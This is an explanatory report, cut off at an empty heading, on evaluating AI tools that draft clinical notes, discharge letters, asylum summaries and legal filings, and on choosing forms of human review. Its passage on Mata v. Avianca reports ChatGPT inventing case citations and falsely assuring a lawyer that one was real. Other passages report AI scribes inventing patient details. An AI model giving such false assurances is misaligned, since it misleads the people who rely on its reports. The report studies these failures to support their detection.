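In *Fine-Tune, Don't Prompt, Your Language Model to Identify Biased Language*, Landi, Alleva and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of learning from clinical text and training on labelled excerpts, and found that nearly all the benefit came from the labels. Their models had to judge whether a phrase in a clinical note was stigmatising, favourable or neutral towards the patient. After training on about 600 labelled excerpts from maternity notes, a model that had already learned from clinical text scored 96, and one that had learned from general text scored 95. Much larger models that received only instructions and examples in the prompt scored 84 to 87.

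The clinical model's score fell to 66 on notes from another hospital, which covered many specialties. The meaning of a word can change with the setting. "Difficult" is neutral when it describes a delivery, but judgemental when a doctor calls a patient a "difficult historian", meaning someone who gives a poor account of their illness.

#### Training on a whole field

Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, tried broader training without task-specific labels. They collected 5.1 billion words of German medical text from the web, trained three general models on it, and then merged each with its original version to restore its ability to follow instructions. Average scores on medical exam questions rose by six to seven points for two models with about 7 billion weights, and by three points for one with 24 billion.

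When another model judged answers to open questions, the better of the two small trained models beat its original version about two times in three. Its win rate against the general 24-billion-parameter model rose from 9% to 31%, so it still usually lost. The trained 24-billion-parameter model did worse than its original version. After training, one small model mixed languages in 207 of 216 answers, up from 12, and both small models became wordier.

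Specialist training can thus partly make up for a model's smaller size. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) found the same with an earlier generation of models. Clinical models matched or slightly beat general ones 3.5 times larger, but a clinical model could not match one 13.5 times larger. This matters to a hospital that must keep records on its own computers and cannot run the largest models.

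Legal training has produced bigger gains. In *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data*, Bashir, Khalid and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 write questions and answers from German statutes. The questions ranged from the content of a single clause to cases involving several sections. Two small models trained on these gained 4 to 40 points on four legal tests, while their scores on general knowledge and reasoning changed by less than three points. The quality of the questions mattered, since a simpler set lowered one model's score by up to 7.6 points.

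The 40-point gain took Gemma 3, a Google model, from 36.8% to 76.4% on open questions about the German Civil Code. GPT-5, with its reasoning set to the minimum, scored 74.7%. Gemma gained only eight points on multiple-choice questions about the same code, so part of the larger gain may have come from learning what kind of written answer scores well. On open questions about real legal documents, which contained a lot of irrelevant material, the trained Gemma scored 54.5%, well below GPT-5's 77.2%.

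### When the model has the source

These results are compatible because the tasks require different skills. A symptom detector chooses from a few labels and learns from examples how annotators apply them. A model that reads a patient's whole file has to find the relevant passage, work out what a "no" applies to and put events in order. Those are mostly general language skills, and knowledge of the field matters less when the file supplies the facts.

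*MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026) compared Gemma with MedGemma, its medically trained version, both with 27 billion weights. The models wrote conclusions for 81 published meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. Three other models graded each conclusion from 0 to 5 against the published one.

| What the model received | MedGemma | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| The title only | 2.17 | 1.77 |
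| The title and abstracts found by a search | 2.68 | 2.37 |
| The title and the right abstracts | 2.72 | 2.58 |
| The title and abstracts with their findings reversed | 1.00 | 0.98 |

MedGemma had a clear lead over Gemma when it could rely only on what it had learned. With the right abstracts, the lead shrank to 0.14, which Ha and colleagues found just short of statistically significant. The abstracts raised Gemma's score by 0.81, twice MedGemma's original lead. People with medical or biological training also rated 20 of the conclusions. Their ratings did not differ significantly between the models, with or without sources, but a sample this small could easily miss a real difference.

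The gap was larger when a search program chose the abstracts, so medical knowledge may still help when the search misses something. But medical knowledge did not protect against false sources. When given reversed findings, every model in the study, including larger ones, wrote a coherent but false conclusion. A specialist model may therefore be as likely as a general one to repeat an error in a patient's file.

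A study of real hospital records, which are messier than research abstracts, supports the same conclusion. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records*, Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) asked models 1,664 questions about 183 patients, with each patient's full record in the prompt. Model size affected accuracy far more than medical training did. At 27 billion weights, MedGemma answered 92.1% correctly and Gemma 92.7%. At 4 billion, MedGemma scored 74.5% and Gemma 72.6%.

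Exam results can hide a drop in performance after specialist training. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) found that several medically trained models improved on exam questions but did worse than their base models on a test closer to real clinical records. This is probably because much of their training material came from exams or other models, and neither closely resembles a patient's file.

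### Whether specialists are generally overconfident

Researchers measure overconfidence by comparing a model's confidence with how often it is right. In a well-calibrated model the two match, so about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

The Finnish study found that MedGemma was underconfident at 27 billion weights, the opposite of the problem Keng and Sun found. Its calibration error was 19 points, compared with 4.5 for Gemma. At 4 billion weights, MedGemma was the better calibrated of the two. *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs* (2026), which covers questions about medical images, reports an error of 44 points for a medical model and 28 for a general one, but those two models differ in more than their medical training. Doll and colleagues had GPT-4.1 look for overconfident answers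 and found far fewer from the small models after medical training, although this measures how confident the answers sound, not the probabilities the models assign to them.

Specialist training can make a model more or less confident. A general model isn't necessarily safer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that training models to follow instructions makes their calibration worse. Training aimed at calibration can help. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4.1 mini learned to state its confidence more accurately, and the improvement carried over to medical and legal questions outside its training.

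### What a buyer should ask for

A vendor offering a specialist model should show how the model compares with the general model it was built from and with the best general model the buyer could use instead. The comparison should use the buyer's own documents, because Landi and colleagues' model lost 30 points when it was applied to another hospital's notes. Each model should receive the same instructions and source material. Otherwise, one may score higher only because it had a better prompt or search program.

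A hospital buying a discharge tool should ask for separate results on negation, hedges, family history and the other common misreadings, because an overall score doesn't show how well a tool handles each one. In the Finnish study, accuracy on whether a patient had received treatment before surgery ranged from 4.7% to 98.7% across the systems. The hospital should also test the exact version it will run. When Saukkoriipi and colleagues compressed one large model to save memory, its accuracy fell from 95.3% to 65.1%, although a different setting that saved even more memory lowered accuracy by only three points.

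The vendor should report how well the tool's confidence matches its accuracy in the same test. Suppose the invented hospital's tool attaches a confidence score to each of its 1,000 monthly summaries, and a careful check finds all 50 misreadings.

| Tool's confidence that the summary is correct | Summaries | Misreadings to expect | Misreadings found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 800 | 8 | 30 |
| 90% | 200 | 20 | 20 |

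Although the calibration error is only about two points, 30 of the 50 misreadings are in the summaries the tool rates as safest. The hospital needs the number of misreadings at each confidence level before it uses confidence to choose which drafts a person reads.

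## Measuring misreadings before deployment

To get those numbers, the hospital needs people to compare the tool's drafts with the hospital's records and count the misreadings. It has to choose the documents, define the errors, have two experts label the drafts, and then run the tool alongside normal work before anyone relies on it.

### Choosing the documents

The error rate depends heavily on the material, which is another reason to test on real records from the hospital's own wards. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran three commercial AI scribes on 142 consultations from four sources and collected 565 notes. They found errors in 43% of the notes on British consultations between real clinicians and actors, 28% of the notes on simulated American consultations, and only 18% of the notes on consultations they had scripted themselves with deliberate traps.

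A random sample will contain few of the passages that the tool tends to misread. The hospital should add extra files with hedges, negations, family history and local abbreviations, then correct for the imbalance. Suppose a fifth of the hospital's files are full of such language, and the tool misreads 15% of these and 2.5% of the rest. A test set with equal numbers of each would show an error rate of 8.75%. Weighting each group by its real share gives 0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 2.5% = 5%, which is the rate the hospital would see in use.

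The team should set some files aside until the end, because it will probably adjust the prompt after seeing the first errors, and a prompt tuned on one set of documents tends to perform better on that set than on new ones. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), Fox, Markham and colleagues had a program rewrite the instructions of an automatic error checker. The winning version scored 5.2 points better than the original on the 20 consultations used to select it, but no better on 47 others.

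### Error categories and severity grades

The hospital needs a written list of error types before anyone starts labelling. Fox and colleagues use four classes that are common in audits of AI scribes: omissions, additions, wrong statements, and irrelevant or misplaced text. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) present CREOLA, which divides invented content into outright fabrications, false negations, causes that nobody stated, and unrelated topics that the model has run together. The study protocol *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)* has seven categories, including instructions that the model has made unsafe by simplifying them, and contradictions between sections.

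Any list of error types needs a category for unexpected errors. In one consultation in the scribe census, the clinician proposed a thumb splint, then immediately switched to a wrist brace. Two products recorded the splint as the treatment given. The clinician had mentioned the splint, so the products had not invented it, and Fox and colleagues could not fit the error into any of their categories. They also did not search for biased language, and they report it as unmeasured rather than as zero.

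The list must also settle borderline cases, such as whether a reasonable inference counts as an error, as with the Brazilian patient on metformin. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's study in which the share of flagged notes fell from 35.2% to 9.1% once the researchers accepted clinically reasonable inferences. The list should also settle whether a fact counts as missing when it appears in the wrong section. Fox and colleagues rechecked 40 suspected omissions that their procedure had rejected and found that ten had been rejected because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note.

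Severity grades should describe what could happen if nobody corrects the error, because the hospital wants to know what its reviewers must catch. Asgari and colleagues call an error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. For major errors, they combine likelihood with the level of harm, which ranges from a brief upset for one patient to several deaths.

Taylor (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, reports a pilot at a Californian health system in which physicians graded errors from 0 to 5. They gave a 2 to a note that listed an anxiety drug the patient's spouse was taking, a 3 to a false statement that a patient took methadone, and a 4 to a false statement that a patient had diabetes. They gave a 5 to the omission of a CT scan that the clinician had discussed. Taylor warns that the grades were subjective. Another group of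 physicians could easily rank these errors differently.

Written criteria make grading more consistent. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, two AI models that graded the same clinical details without written criteria agreed only slightly more than chance would predict, with a kappa of 0.18 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Another pair of models, using written criteria, reached 0.66 on a larger set of details. A physician who graded 20 facts by the same criteria matched the AI grading on 14 and was one grade away on the other six.

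### Two experts, working separately

Two people who know the field should label each draft without seeing each other's answers. Asgari and colleagues had two doctors check every sentence of a note against the transcript, then every sentence of the transcript against the note. The second check finds omissions. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

The experts should compare the draft with the source, not with the letter a clinician wrote at the time. Fox and colleagues checked 98 clinicians' reference notes from two public collections and found material discrepancies with the transcript in every one, averaging 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. If the hospital treated such letters as the right answer, it would penalise the tool for being correct where the letter was wrong, and would miss errors that appeared in both.

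The experts also should not just confirm a list of suspected errors. In the census, Fox and colleagues showed two clinicians 46 such items between them, some that their procedure had accepted as errors and some that it had rejected. The clinicians called 45 of the 46 genuine, including all 13 rejected ones. Nearly all of them may have been genuine, or people asked to check a flag may tend to accept it. This exercise cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

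The raw percentage of agreement can be misleading, because two people who both call most drafts correct will agree often by chance. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two models that vetted suspected errors for the census agreed on 86.2% of them. Both rejected most of them, so they would have agreed on about 75% by chance, and their kappa was only 0.44. Clinicians do not necessarily do better. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors were genuine, and their agreement was 0.24 on a similar measure.

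When agreement is low, the experts should discuss the cases they disagreed on, rewrite the definitions and label a new batch. The hospital should also keep each expert's original count. If one finds misreadings in 4% of drafts and the other in 7%, the average of 5.5% doesn't show how much the result depends on the reader.

### Running the tool without using its output

Next, in what is often called a silent trial, the tool drafts summaries for current patients while clinicians keep writing their own, and no draft reaches a patient or the record. The tool now works from files as they are at discharge, when a test result may still be outstanding or a doctor may have just changed a prescription.

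Some tools invent details when information is missing. The scribes in the census worked without patient records, and when a patient's name was inaudible, one called the patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug. Excluding invented identities and dates from the error count lowers the share of notes with an error from 31.3% to 24.8%. A silent trial would show whether a tool connected to the hospital's records avoids these errors or makes others when the record and the conversation disagree.

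The AIM-HEALTH protocol describes an observational study in which the treating physician completes a structured evaluation of each AI-written discharge document. In a silent trial, the physician should finish their own letter before opening the draft, so that the draft cannot influence it.

The hospital can then have the two experts also label the clinicians' letters, using the same definitions. Without this comparison, it cannot tell whether the tool would make its letters better or worse. Asgari and colleagues had clinicians write notes from the same kind of transcripts. The clinicians' notes contained slightly more invented content than the model's but fewer omissions. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's study that found invented content in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes on the same visits.

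A one-month silent trial at the invented hospital would produce 1,000 drafts. If the experts read 200 of these, they could expect to find about ten misreadings but only one serious error, and more than a third of such samples would contain no serious error. A sample of this size is enough to find common problems, but deciding to review less requires far more evidence.

### Why published error rates differ

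Three sets of figures on AI-written clinical notes seem to contradict each other.

| | Notes | Who looked for errors | Omissions | Invented content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | 450, from mock consultations | Two doctors, then a senior clinician | 3.45% of transcript sentences | 1.47% of note sentences |
| Taylor | 356 of 7,545, from real visits | The physician who saw the patient | 18% of notes | 11.5% of notes |
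| Fox and colleagues | 565, from recorded or scripted consultations | AI models, with clinicians checking samples | 15.4% of notes | Additions were 29% of the errors found |

Much of the gap between Asgari and colleagues' 1.47% and Taylor's 11.5% arises because the first is a share of sentences and the second is a share of whole notes. The doctors in Asgari's study labelled 12,999 sentences in 450 notes, or about 29 per note. If each sentence independently has a 1.47% chance of containing something invented, the chance that a 29-sentence note contains nothing invented is 0.9853²⁹, or about 65%. About 35% of notes would then contain at least one invented statement, which is about three times Taylor's figure.

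This calculation assumes that one invented sentence in a note makes another no more likely, which was not true here. One experiment, in which the model listed facts before writing the note, accounted for 54 of the 191 invented sentences but only 25 of the 450 notes. When errors cluster like this, fewer notes are affected, so the true share of affected notes is probably below 35%. From the sentence counts alone, the share could be anywhere from less than 2%, if invented sentences filled whole notes, to 42%, if each was in a different note.

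With about 110 transcript sentences per note and a 3.45% omission rate per sentence, the same calculation implies that 98% of notes would have at least one omission. Clustering may explain part of the difference from Taylor's 18%, but the definitions also differ. Asgari and colleagues' doctors searched the whole transcript for relevant sentences that were not in the note, and they judged only a sixth of the omissions to be major. Taylor's physicians reported, typically about four hours after the visit and without a transcript, whether the draft left out something they would have written.

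Physicians in the Californian pilot found severe errors, rated 4 or 5, in 19 of the 356 drafts (5.3%). That is about ten times the share of serious errors assumed for the invented hospital. The physicians had volunteered for the pilot, and most rated fewer than the 20 notes requested, so the figure may not hold for the other 7,189 notes.

#### One set of notes, several error rates

Fox and colleagues show most clearly how much the error rate can depend on the definition of an error. For their census, Claude Opus 5 searched each note 12 times and proposed 13,678 possible errors, of which 5,898 passed its own filter for importance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then reviewed each of these, with instructions to reject it if they could justify doing so, and a third model settled disagreements. The remaining 618 errors were in 177 notes, or 31.3% of those searched.

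The researchers then took 1,295 of the suspected errors, from 115 notes, and changed the instruction to tell Claude to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, however minor.

| Reviewer and instruction | Suspected errors confirmed | Notes with a confirmed error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, reject if defensible | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, reject if defensible | 17.8% | 54.8% |
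| Claude Opus 5, keep if worth correcting | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The same 115 notes have an error rate of 28%, 55% or 97%, depending on the reviewer and the instruction. Fox and colleagues do not treat any of these as the true rate. The strict instruction also changed the mix of errors, because a wrong dose is easy to prove and an omission is usually a matter of judgement. Their procedure confirmed 32% of suspected errors in doses and measurements but only 6% of suspected omissions. Omissions therefore made up 23% of the census's errors, compared with 54% to 86% in three audits by human reviewers.

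A hospital comparing two vendors should apply the same written definition to both tools and ask how each vendor arrived at any rate it advertises. Commercial interests are another reason to ask. All of Asgari's team worked for Tortus AI, whose product supplied the first prompts they tested. Their best two prompts produced one or two major inventions in 25 notes, but the team had refined its prompts by comparing results on the same consultations, so the prompts might do worse on new consultations. Fox and colleagues build commercial evaluation tools and stand to gain if buyers worry about measurement, but they used none of their commercial products to produce the census and have published their prompts and all 618 findings.

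### What a second model can check

Expert labelling is slow, so hospitals will be tempted to have another model do it. This model, called a judge, receives the source and the draft and flags problems. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tests whether judges can find omissions.

To get notes with nothing important missing, Fox and colleagues had a model list the facts in each transcript and repaired a reference note until it contained them. They then deleted one fact from a copy, and other models checked that the fact was gone and that the note still read naturally. Attempts to remove every trace of a fact failed this check 44% of the time, often because the note also stated the fact elsewhere. The researchers also deliberately left a fragment or restatement of the deleted fact in some copies. The final test had 293 notes with an omission and 202 with added or altered content, each paired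 with its clean version.

Eight simple judges, all built on the same GPT model, scored the clean and flawed versions of each note. When the flaw was added or altered content, they ranked the flawed note below the clean one in 79% to 94% of pairs, counting a tie as half. When the flaw was an omission, they did so in 50% to 63% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. In practice a hospital has only one version of each draft, and the judges were of little use for finding omissions in a single note. The best judge that gave a score flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the clean ones. One that answered yes or no flagged 42% and 32%, respectively.

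Fox and colleagues think the judge misses omissions because they leave no text to point at. They tried telling the judge to check for completeness, asking for a score instead of a verdict, combining eight answers, and having a program rewrite the prompt. These changes mostly affected how often the judge raised an alarm, whether or not anything was missing. A direct instruction to report omissions helped more. It raised detection from 13% to 26% with no extra false alarms, but the judge still flagged 12% of clean notes.

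#### Checking one fact at a time

The model did better when it listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. Fox and colleagues did this in two ways. A pipeline of separate steps flagged a note if any critical fact was missing, and cost $0.45 per note. A single long prompt that let the model reason did all the steps at once for about $0.05 per note. The table shows how each performed on the planted omissions and on 261 of the commercial scribes' notes from the census.

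| Method | Planted omissions found | Clean notes flagged | Scribe notes with an omission flagged | Other scribe notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate steps | 24.6% | 2.7% | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Single prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | 85.1% | 44.2% |

Both methods raised far more alarms on the scribes' notes, so a threshold set on planted errors can't be relied on for a real tool. Some of these alarms may have been right, since the census had cleared those notes only by its strict standard. After Fox and colleagues reset the single prompt's threshold, the prompt flagged 32.2% of the notes with an omission and 5.2% of the others. The pipeline's one advantage is that it identifies the missing fact, so a reviewer knows what to look for.

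Both methods did badly when a fact was missing from its proper place but appeared elsewhere in the note. A doctor who reads only the medication section would miss such a fact. The pipeline found none of 57 such cases, and the single prompt found four.

Suppose that 20 of the invented hospital's 1,000 monthly drafts omit something important. If the rates for planted errors held, the single prompt would flag about seven of them, along with 61 of the 980 other drafts. Someone who opened all 68 would find an omission in roughly one in nine. Reviewing flagged drafts is a reasonable way to collect examples, but the other 13 or so omissions would be in unflagged drafts, so the hospital cannot treat those drafts as checked.

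The simple judges were given no time to reason, as is often done in practice to save money. When given time to reason, one of them improved from 57% to 67% on pairs with an omission. Stronger models may do better, but the hospital should first test any judge against its two experts' labels.

#### When models found more than specialists

Targeted Oncology's *AI Models May Serve as Scalable Adjunct to Oncology Documentation Workflows* (2026) reports a much more favourable result. In a study published in JCO Clinical Cancer Informatics, May and colleagues planted errors in synthetic cancer records. In complex discharge summaries, Gemini 2.5 Pro found 97.8% of the errors and o4-mini found 87.8%, while oncology specialists found 47.8% on average. Gemma 3, a smaller model that a hospital could run on its own computers, found 35.6%.

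The difference probably lies in the kind of error. The examples in Targeted Oncology's report are wrong chemotherapy regimens and conflicting laboratory values, both of which appear in the text, where a model can check them. Fox and colleagues' judges were also good at finding wrong statements. The Targeted Oncology report says false alarms remain a concern but gives no false-alarm rates. Without those rates, a high detection rate means little, because a checker that flagged everything would find every error. The specialists' score also comes from a test on synthetic records, so it may not show how well clinicians catch errors in drafts they have to send.

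A sensible division of work would be for a strong model to search for wrong or invented statements while people use a list of facts to look for what is missing.

### What planted errors and general benchmarks cannot show

Planted errors can be used to measure what share of known errors a checker finds, but not how often a tool makes errors, because the researchers decide how many to plant. They also tend to be simpler than real ones. Each of Fox and colleagues' test notes contained one planted error, whereas a real note may have several. Their pipeline flagged 2.0 facts per note as missing from the commercial scribes' notes, compared with 1.1 in the planted set. Wrong statements were also harder to find outside the planted set. One judge ranked 94% of the planted pairs correctly, but only 83% of pairs from a separate set of physician-labelled errors.

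Records of real corrections can supply errors that are more natural. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models*, collected 4,480 hospital reports whose revision records show mistakes from ordinary practice. A hospital could build a similar set from its own amended letters. Such a set leaves out mistakes that nobody noticed, which may be the hardest to find.

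General benchmarks have a different weakness. They usually test a model, but the hospital is buying a product with its own prompt, templates and connections to the record. In the census, one scribe repeatedly left out the diagnosis that the clinician had told the patient, in both of its note formats. The other two scribes' notes showed no such pattern. Fox and colleagues attribute the error to how that product lays out its notes, so no test of the underlying model would have revealed it.

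## Forms of human review and what the law requires

Once the hospital knows roughly how often its tool misreads a record, it has to decide who reads the drafts and whether they read them before or after release. The table compares five forms of review at this invented hospital, whose 1,000 monthly drafts include 50 misreadings, five of them serious. The assumptions are that checking a draft against the record takes six minutes, that every reader catches one misreading in three, and that the hospital's escalation rule selects 200 drafts containing half of the serious misreadings.

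| Form of review | What it can prevent | What it can only discover | Monthly cost | When it fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-release review of every draft | About 1.7 of the 5 serious errors | Recurring faults in the tool, if reviewers log their corrections | 100 hours | Errors act quickly or nobody can undo them |
| A second independent reader, also before release | About 2.8 of the 5 | Roughly how many errors both readers missed | 200 hours | One error could kill someone or cost them their liberty |
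| Escalation only | About 0.8 of the 5 | Nothing about the drafts that nobody escalates | 20 hours | A rule can pick out the dangerous drafts in advance |
| Retrospective review of every draft | No errors, but a quick correction may prevent the harm | About 1.7 serious errors, after release | 100 hours, plus the time to correct letters already sent | Errors act slowly and someone can reverse them |
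| Sampled review of 100 drafts | About 0.2 of the 5 before release, none after it | The tool's error rate and any change in it | 10 hours | Errors are minor or reversible, or another form of review needs checking |

The second reader costs as much as the first but catches fewer errors, because the first has already removed a third of them. Together they catch about 28 of the 50 misreadings, compared with 17 for one reader, but only if the second reader works from the patient's record without seeing the first reader's corrections. Two doctors from the same ward may well misunderstand the same abbreviation, and then the second catches fewer of the errors the first missed.

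A second reader also lets the hospital estimate the total number of errors, including those neither reader caught. Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next, and the same arithmetic works for misreadings. If each reader finds 17 errors and six of these are the same, the estimated total is 17 × 17 / 6, or about 48. If the readers tend to miss the same difficult errors, their finds will overlap more and the estimate will be too low.

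Sampling has a similar problem. The 100 sampled drafts contain five misreadings on average, but a reader who catches one in three will report an error rate of about 1.7%. The hospital should have two experts label the sample, as in its test before deployment, or divide the reported rate by the reader's measured catch rate.

Escalation takes little reviewer time because most drafts go out unread, so the rule for choosing which drafts people read is critical. The rule can be a list of risky drugs, or another model can select the drafts. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) proposes a chain of models. Cheap models sort the documents, mid-priced ones look for discrepancies, and the most capable re-examine the doubtful cases. People see only the cases that are still unresolved or especially risky. Without the re-examination, false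 alarms from the mid-priced models would soon overload human reviewers.

That worry is reasonable, given how many clean notes the automatic checkers flagged in Fox and colleagues' tests. But each extra model could also dismiss a real error, so the hospital should check a sample of the drafts that the chain clears. Low confidence from the drafting tool could also trigger escalation, provided that its confidence is lower when it is wrong.

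### Matching the form to the error

The choice of review form depends mainly on whether anyone can undo an error, how quickly it could cause harm, and whether someone later in the process would notice it. The answers can differ between parts of the same discharge summary.

A wrong dose of a blood thinner may start to act on the day the patient goes home, and nobody can undo a bleed in the brain. The dispensing pharmacist might question an absurd dose but would probably pass a wrong but plausible one. Someone has to check the dose before release, because a retrospective review on the third day would be too late for some patients.

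When a discharge letter omits a follow-up scan, the harm develops over months, so retrospective review can catch the omission in time, but only if someone compares the letter with the record. The family doctor who receives the letter can't tell that the scan is missing. The hospital could make the comparison within a week of discharge, but it would then have to contact patients and doctors about letters they had already read. Checking the follow-up plan before release is probably simpler.

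A wrong billing code is easier to put right. An insurer or auditor may query it, and the hospital can issue a corrected bill. Reviewing a monthly sample may be enough if the code stays in the billing system. If it also enters the patient's medical record, other people may act on it, as happened when the London man was invited to diabetic screening.

Zabolotnii and colleagues similarly argue for concentrating checks on clinically critical findings instead of giving every statement the same attention. The hospital could require the reviewer to check medicines, allergies and follow-up plans against the record first, then read the rest. The risk is that reviewers will check only those items. Checking a sample of complete letters line by line would show whether serious errors are appearing in the parts that reviewers skim.

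### What reviewers need

The doctor who treated the patient is usually the best first reader, because that doctor may know, for example, that nobody applied a splint the draft mentions. A pharmacist is a better choice for the second check of the medicines. Someone who did neither review should check the sample of reviewed drafts, since people are bad at spotting errors they have already missed.

A competent reviewer knows how the tool fails. *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025) is a consensus report on using AI to monitor the safety of medicines, written by a working group of regulators, companies and academics at the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS). The group recommends training staff in how a tool works as well as how to operate it, and telling them where its known limitations call for a human decision. It wants reviewers to feel free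 to challenge an output but stay open to the possibility that a surprising one is correct.

CIOMS also warns that automation may leave organisations with fewer specialists, with less varied experience. That would eventually weaken review, because a doctor who has never written a discharge summary may struggle to see what is missing from one. A hospital could guard against this by having junior doctors write some summaries from scratch.

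Reviewers need the source open beside the draft, ideally with a link from each statement to the passage it is based on. These links don't show what the draft leaves out, so reviewers also need the full record and enough time to read the relevant parts.

At six minutes a draft, the hypothetical hospital needs 100 hours of review a month, roughly two-thirds of a full-time job. If managers approve the tool because they expect it to save time, and then schedule no time for checking, doctors will check less. Zabolotnii and colleagues cite research in which physicians still needed considerable time to verify AI-written reports, even when the text was good, because they remained professionally and legally responsible for it.

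A reviewer also needs the power to reject a draft and write the letter without it. The software should keep a draft out of the record until someone accepts it, and should block any draft a reviewer has marked as wrong until a corrected version replaces it. This might have stopped the London checker from saving the wrong version.

Stopping the tool altogether is a separate power, often held by someone else. CIOMS uses three terms from the European Commission's ethics guidelines for these roles. A *human in the loop* can intervene in every decision, a *human on the loop* monitors the system as it runs, and a *human in command* decides whether and when to use it. At the hospital, these might be the discharging doctor, the person who checks the monthly sample and the medical director. A doctor who finds three wrong doses in a morning should know whom to call to have the tool switched off that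 day.

### Asylum interview summaries

In the Home Office's pilot of its interview summaries, specialists checked every summary, and a sample of decisions was reviewed later. When the specialists rejected a summary, the case went ahead as usual without it, so they had little reason to let a doubtful one through.

The Home Office found that caseworkers with summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, a saving of 32%. This figure excludes the time specialists took to check the summaries. If checking a summary against a 50-page transcript took more than 23 minutes, the department used more staff time than it saved.

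The evaluation also does not give the share of errors that the specialists caught. Of the caseworkers who answered a survey, 23% were not fully confident in the summaries that had passed the check. They may have spotted errors that the specialists missed, or they may have been wary of a new tool.

The tool made no clear difference to the quality of the sampled decisions, but specialists had already removed the worst summaries, so this result is weak evidence of how the tool would perform without that vetting. The pilot was also small, with 334 logged cases in the group with the tool and 95 in the comparison group. None of the 11 people interviewed thought a summary had influenced their decisions, although people may not notice this.

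An asylum seeker can challenge a refusal, so the error is reversible in principle. But applicants cannot see the summaries, and SOAS's *The use of AI in the UK asylum system* points out that the Home Office does not tell them when it uses these tools in their cases. In a legal opinion reported by EIN, an immigration law information service, lawyers say they think applicants could challenge decisions because the tools "create new text for the Decision-Maker to consider" instead of just indexing the evidence.

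Open Rights Group wants an independent inspection, full guidance for caseworkers and remedies for the people affected. Letting each applicant check the summary before the decision would be cheaper than any of these, but many applicants would need an interpreter, and the deadline would have to give them time to get advice.

### Court filings

Courts hold the lawyer who signs a filing responsible for checking it. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who files a document certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal claims rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. The rule predates language models and makes no exception for them.

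In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York federal case, one lawyer did the research with ChatGPT and a colleague signed the filing. The colleague was qualified to review it and could have refused to sign, but he checked it for style and did not read the cases it cited, several of which did not exist. The first lawyer had asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real and accepted its answer that it was. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

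In the British case *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank* (2025), a solicitor relied on legal research that his own client had done with AI tools. Of the 45 citations put before the High Court, 18 were to cases that did not exist. The court held that lawyers have a professional duty to check such research against authoritative sources before using it.

A reviewer can find out whether a case is invented by searching a legal database for a minute or two. It takes longer to check that a real case supports the argument, is quoted accurately and has not been overruled. In 2023 Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, began requiring lawyers to certify that a person would check any AI-drafted text against printed law reports or traditional databases, which ruled out using a second chatbot for the check.

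The opponent or the judge often notices an invented case. Avianca's lawyers looked for the cited decisions, could not find them and told the court. A misreading of a real case is harder to notice, especially when the other side has no lawyer, so a lawyer can't count on the opponent or the judge to find an omitted exception.

### Safety reports on medicines

Drug companies and regulators collect reports of suspected side effects, and the forms of review they use vary with the task. Three examples in the CIOMS report show the range.

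In one, a drug company and its contractor use AI to translate reports into English. The contractor's translators check every translation, and the company then checks a sample of the finished case records. Less than 10% of the translations now need correction. At the time of the report, the team was still checking every translation but was considering checking only a sample, whose size would depend on the language.

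Like an agreement rate, the correction rate is encouraging only if the translators are still reading carefully, so the company's own sample is more valuable evidence. The sample comes from a second organisation, which is accountable to regulators even for its contractor's work.

A second company tested GPT-4 on extracting facts from safety reports. The model filled in an average of 69.4 items per case, of which staff had to correct 2.4. Staff checked every item, using copies of the source in which the software had highlighted the extracted terms. Even with this review, processing a case took an estimated 20 minutes (39%) less than by hand. The trial involved only four people and took place outside routine work, but it suggests that a tool can still save time under full review when reviewers can see where each item came from.

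The third example has no full human check. A regulator uses language-processing software to find duplicate reports among about 8,000 new ones a day, too many for people to confirm. Specialists see the groups of duplicates only when they investigate a particular safety question, and they can then correct which report represents a group. CIOMS notes that the regulator planned periodic audits but did not yet have a firm plan for checking quality.

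Skipping a full check is easier to defend here than for a discharge letter. A missed duplicate usually has little effect on any patient, and specialists can reverse a mistake because the software marks duplicates without deleting them. Many errors in the same direction could still make a drug look safer or more dangerous than it is, which is a reason to audit a random sample as well as the groups that specialists open.

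CIOMS recommends that an organisation use a risk assessment to justify the absence of human oversight in any major process. It also describes checks aimed at one kind of output. If software that sorts reports by seriousness starts to miss serious ones, people can review everything it labels "non-serious" until they understand the fault. A hospital could do the same with letters in which its tool lists no allergies.

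### What the law requires

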